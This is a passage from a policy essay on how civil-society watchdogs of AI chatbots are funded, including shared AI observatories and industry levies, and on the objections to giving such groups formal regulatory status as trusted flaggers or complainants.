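Few organisations are ready to use any of these procedures. *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* reports on a survey by CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, in which only 17% of responding organisations said they tried to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated. About a third said they would like to, and nearly half did no such work. The question covered government surveillance as well as commercial products, so the share that tests chatbots is presumably much lower.

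A lack of money and expertise was among the main obstacles. A Nigerian respondent said the country lacked local experts who could audit companies' systems, so "we cannot credibly challenge powerful deployers". Secrecy was another obstacle. Among respondents, 45% complained that organisations don't disclose when and how they use AI, and 38% complained that developers don't explain how their systems work.

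Even rich countries have few experts, and AI companies are hiring some of them. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California emergency office that receives incident reports. All three finished their work on the report first.

Most watchdogs rely on foundations, which can pay for criticism that no company or government would want to fund. But grants often end before a group can check whether a fix has lasted, and foundations prefer some kinds of work to others. Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute told CIVICUS that people in India who want to work with AI companies on safety can find plenty of money. She said funders lose interest when somebody asks whether the police or welfare services should be using AI at all.

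Company funding is easier to find than other funding, but it is a greater threat to a watchdog's independence. Common Sense Media's harsh rating of ChatGPT shows that such funding doesn't always stop criticism, but the Georgia radio station's critics may have kept quiet in return for having a small legal bill paid.

A levy on the whole industry would at least prevent one company from cutting off a critic's funding. The Oversight Board member writing in Just Security proposes a public interest fund paid for jointly by AI companies. One model is the American Universal Service Fund, which collects money from telecommunications companies to extend phone and internet access. Somebody would still have to decide which watchdogs got the money. If the government decided, an administration that had investigated Media Matters would be unlikely to fund it, and might well fund the Media Research Center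 instead.

Public money can pay for effective opposition to the government if officials don't control how the recipient spends it. An example is the legal challenge to Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used an automated calculation to demand repayment of welfare benefits. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from some 433,000 people. Officials had legal advice against the scheme before it began in 2015 and ran it until 2019, when a case brought by Victoria Legal Aid forced them to confirm that it was unlawful. Victoria Legal Aid is a statutory body funded mostly by the government, so the case is better evidence for public funding at arm's length than for supporting civil society, although ICAAD, a human rights group with foundation funding, cites it as a civil society success in arguing for such support.

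Groups could also share the cost of testing through an AI observatory, which monitors AI systems continuously and publishes what it finds. One observatory could save chatbots' answers every day, keep a stock of secret test questions, and employ the statisticians that ten small charities could not afford separately. *Algorithms under scrutiny*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, recommends that governments require companies to give observatories data, and that funding come through research councils or several donors at once.

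Existing observatories are less independent than the kind proposed. HIIG's list includes one run by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and another run by the European Commission. The OECD's observatory tracks national AI policies, which is useful but won't reveal whether a chatbot gives a child a dangerous answer. HIIG claims that, unlike company audits, an observatory's findings can't be suppressed, yet it later warns that funders may press observatories to soften their criticism. The warning is more believable. Sharing one observatory also concentrates the risk, because a funder who gained control of it would influence the evidence every group used.

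### Objections to formal status

Formal status gives an unelected watchdog group influence that other citizens lack. Germans argued about this in October 2024, when the Federal Network Agency appointed REspect!, a youth foundation's reporting centre, as the country's first trusted flagger. The agency announced that platforms could now quickly remove illegal content, hate and fake news, although much hateful and false speech is legal. Critics called this censorship and noted that the agency's president, Klaus Müller, had been a Green politician. The agency then reworded the announcement to make clear that it meant only illegal material.

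A flagger can't remove anything itself, as defenders of the role usually point out, but a platform that fears a fine may delete a lawful post that an officially approved group has reported. The super-complaint is easier to defend because Ofcom has to weigh the evidence and publish its reasons, and it can decide against the group that complained.

Regulators could also abuse the choice of groups for political ends. A regulator who revives complaints as selectively as the FCC's Brendan Carr did could pick watchdogs the same way. Published criteria, written reasons for rejecting an applicant and a right of appeal would make this harder, and should allow groups on both the left and the right to qualify. But no criteria are entirely neutral. Britain's requirement of regular expert contributions to public debate favours established organisations. Action for Children's Television, which was two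 years old and run by parents when it petitioned the FCC in 1970, might have struggled to meet it.

Approval can also make a group more visible to its opponents. HateAid became a trusted flagger in June 2025, and that December the United States barred its two leaders from entering the country.

Companies complain that watchdogs want incompatible things. Some groups want chatbots to refuse more questions, while others treat refusals as failures or as bias. If every approved group had a right to a formal reply, companies and regulators could spend a lot of time explaining why they had not satisfied all of them.

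The regulator should make those choices, since a company that makes them itself will tend to satisfy whichever critic can hurt it most. Limiting formal complaints to breaches of a law or of the company's own promises would also help, because people who disagree about how cautious a chatbot should be can still agree on whether OpenAI published a loss-of-control tier for Astra.

In return for formal status, groups should publish their methods and funders, adopt the other safeguards against partisanship, and give the company a right of response. The company might get two weeks to examine the evidence before publication, perhaps, and a promise that the group will print its reply. A company could misuse the two weeks to correct only the examples in the report, which is another reason to keep some test questions secret. But the delay would sometimes improve the findings. Common Sense Media, for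 instance, could have dealt with OpenAI's objection about account linking before publishing.
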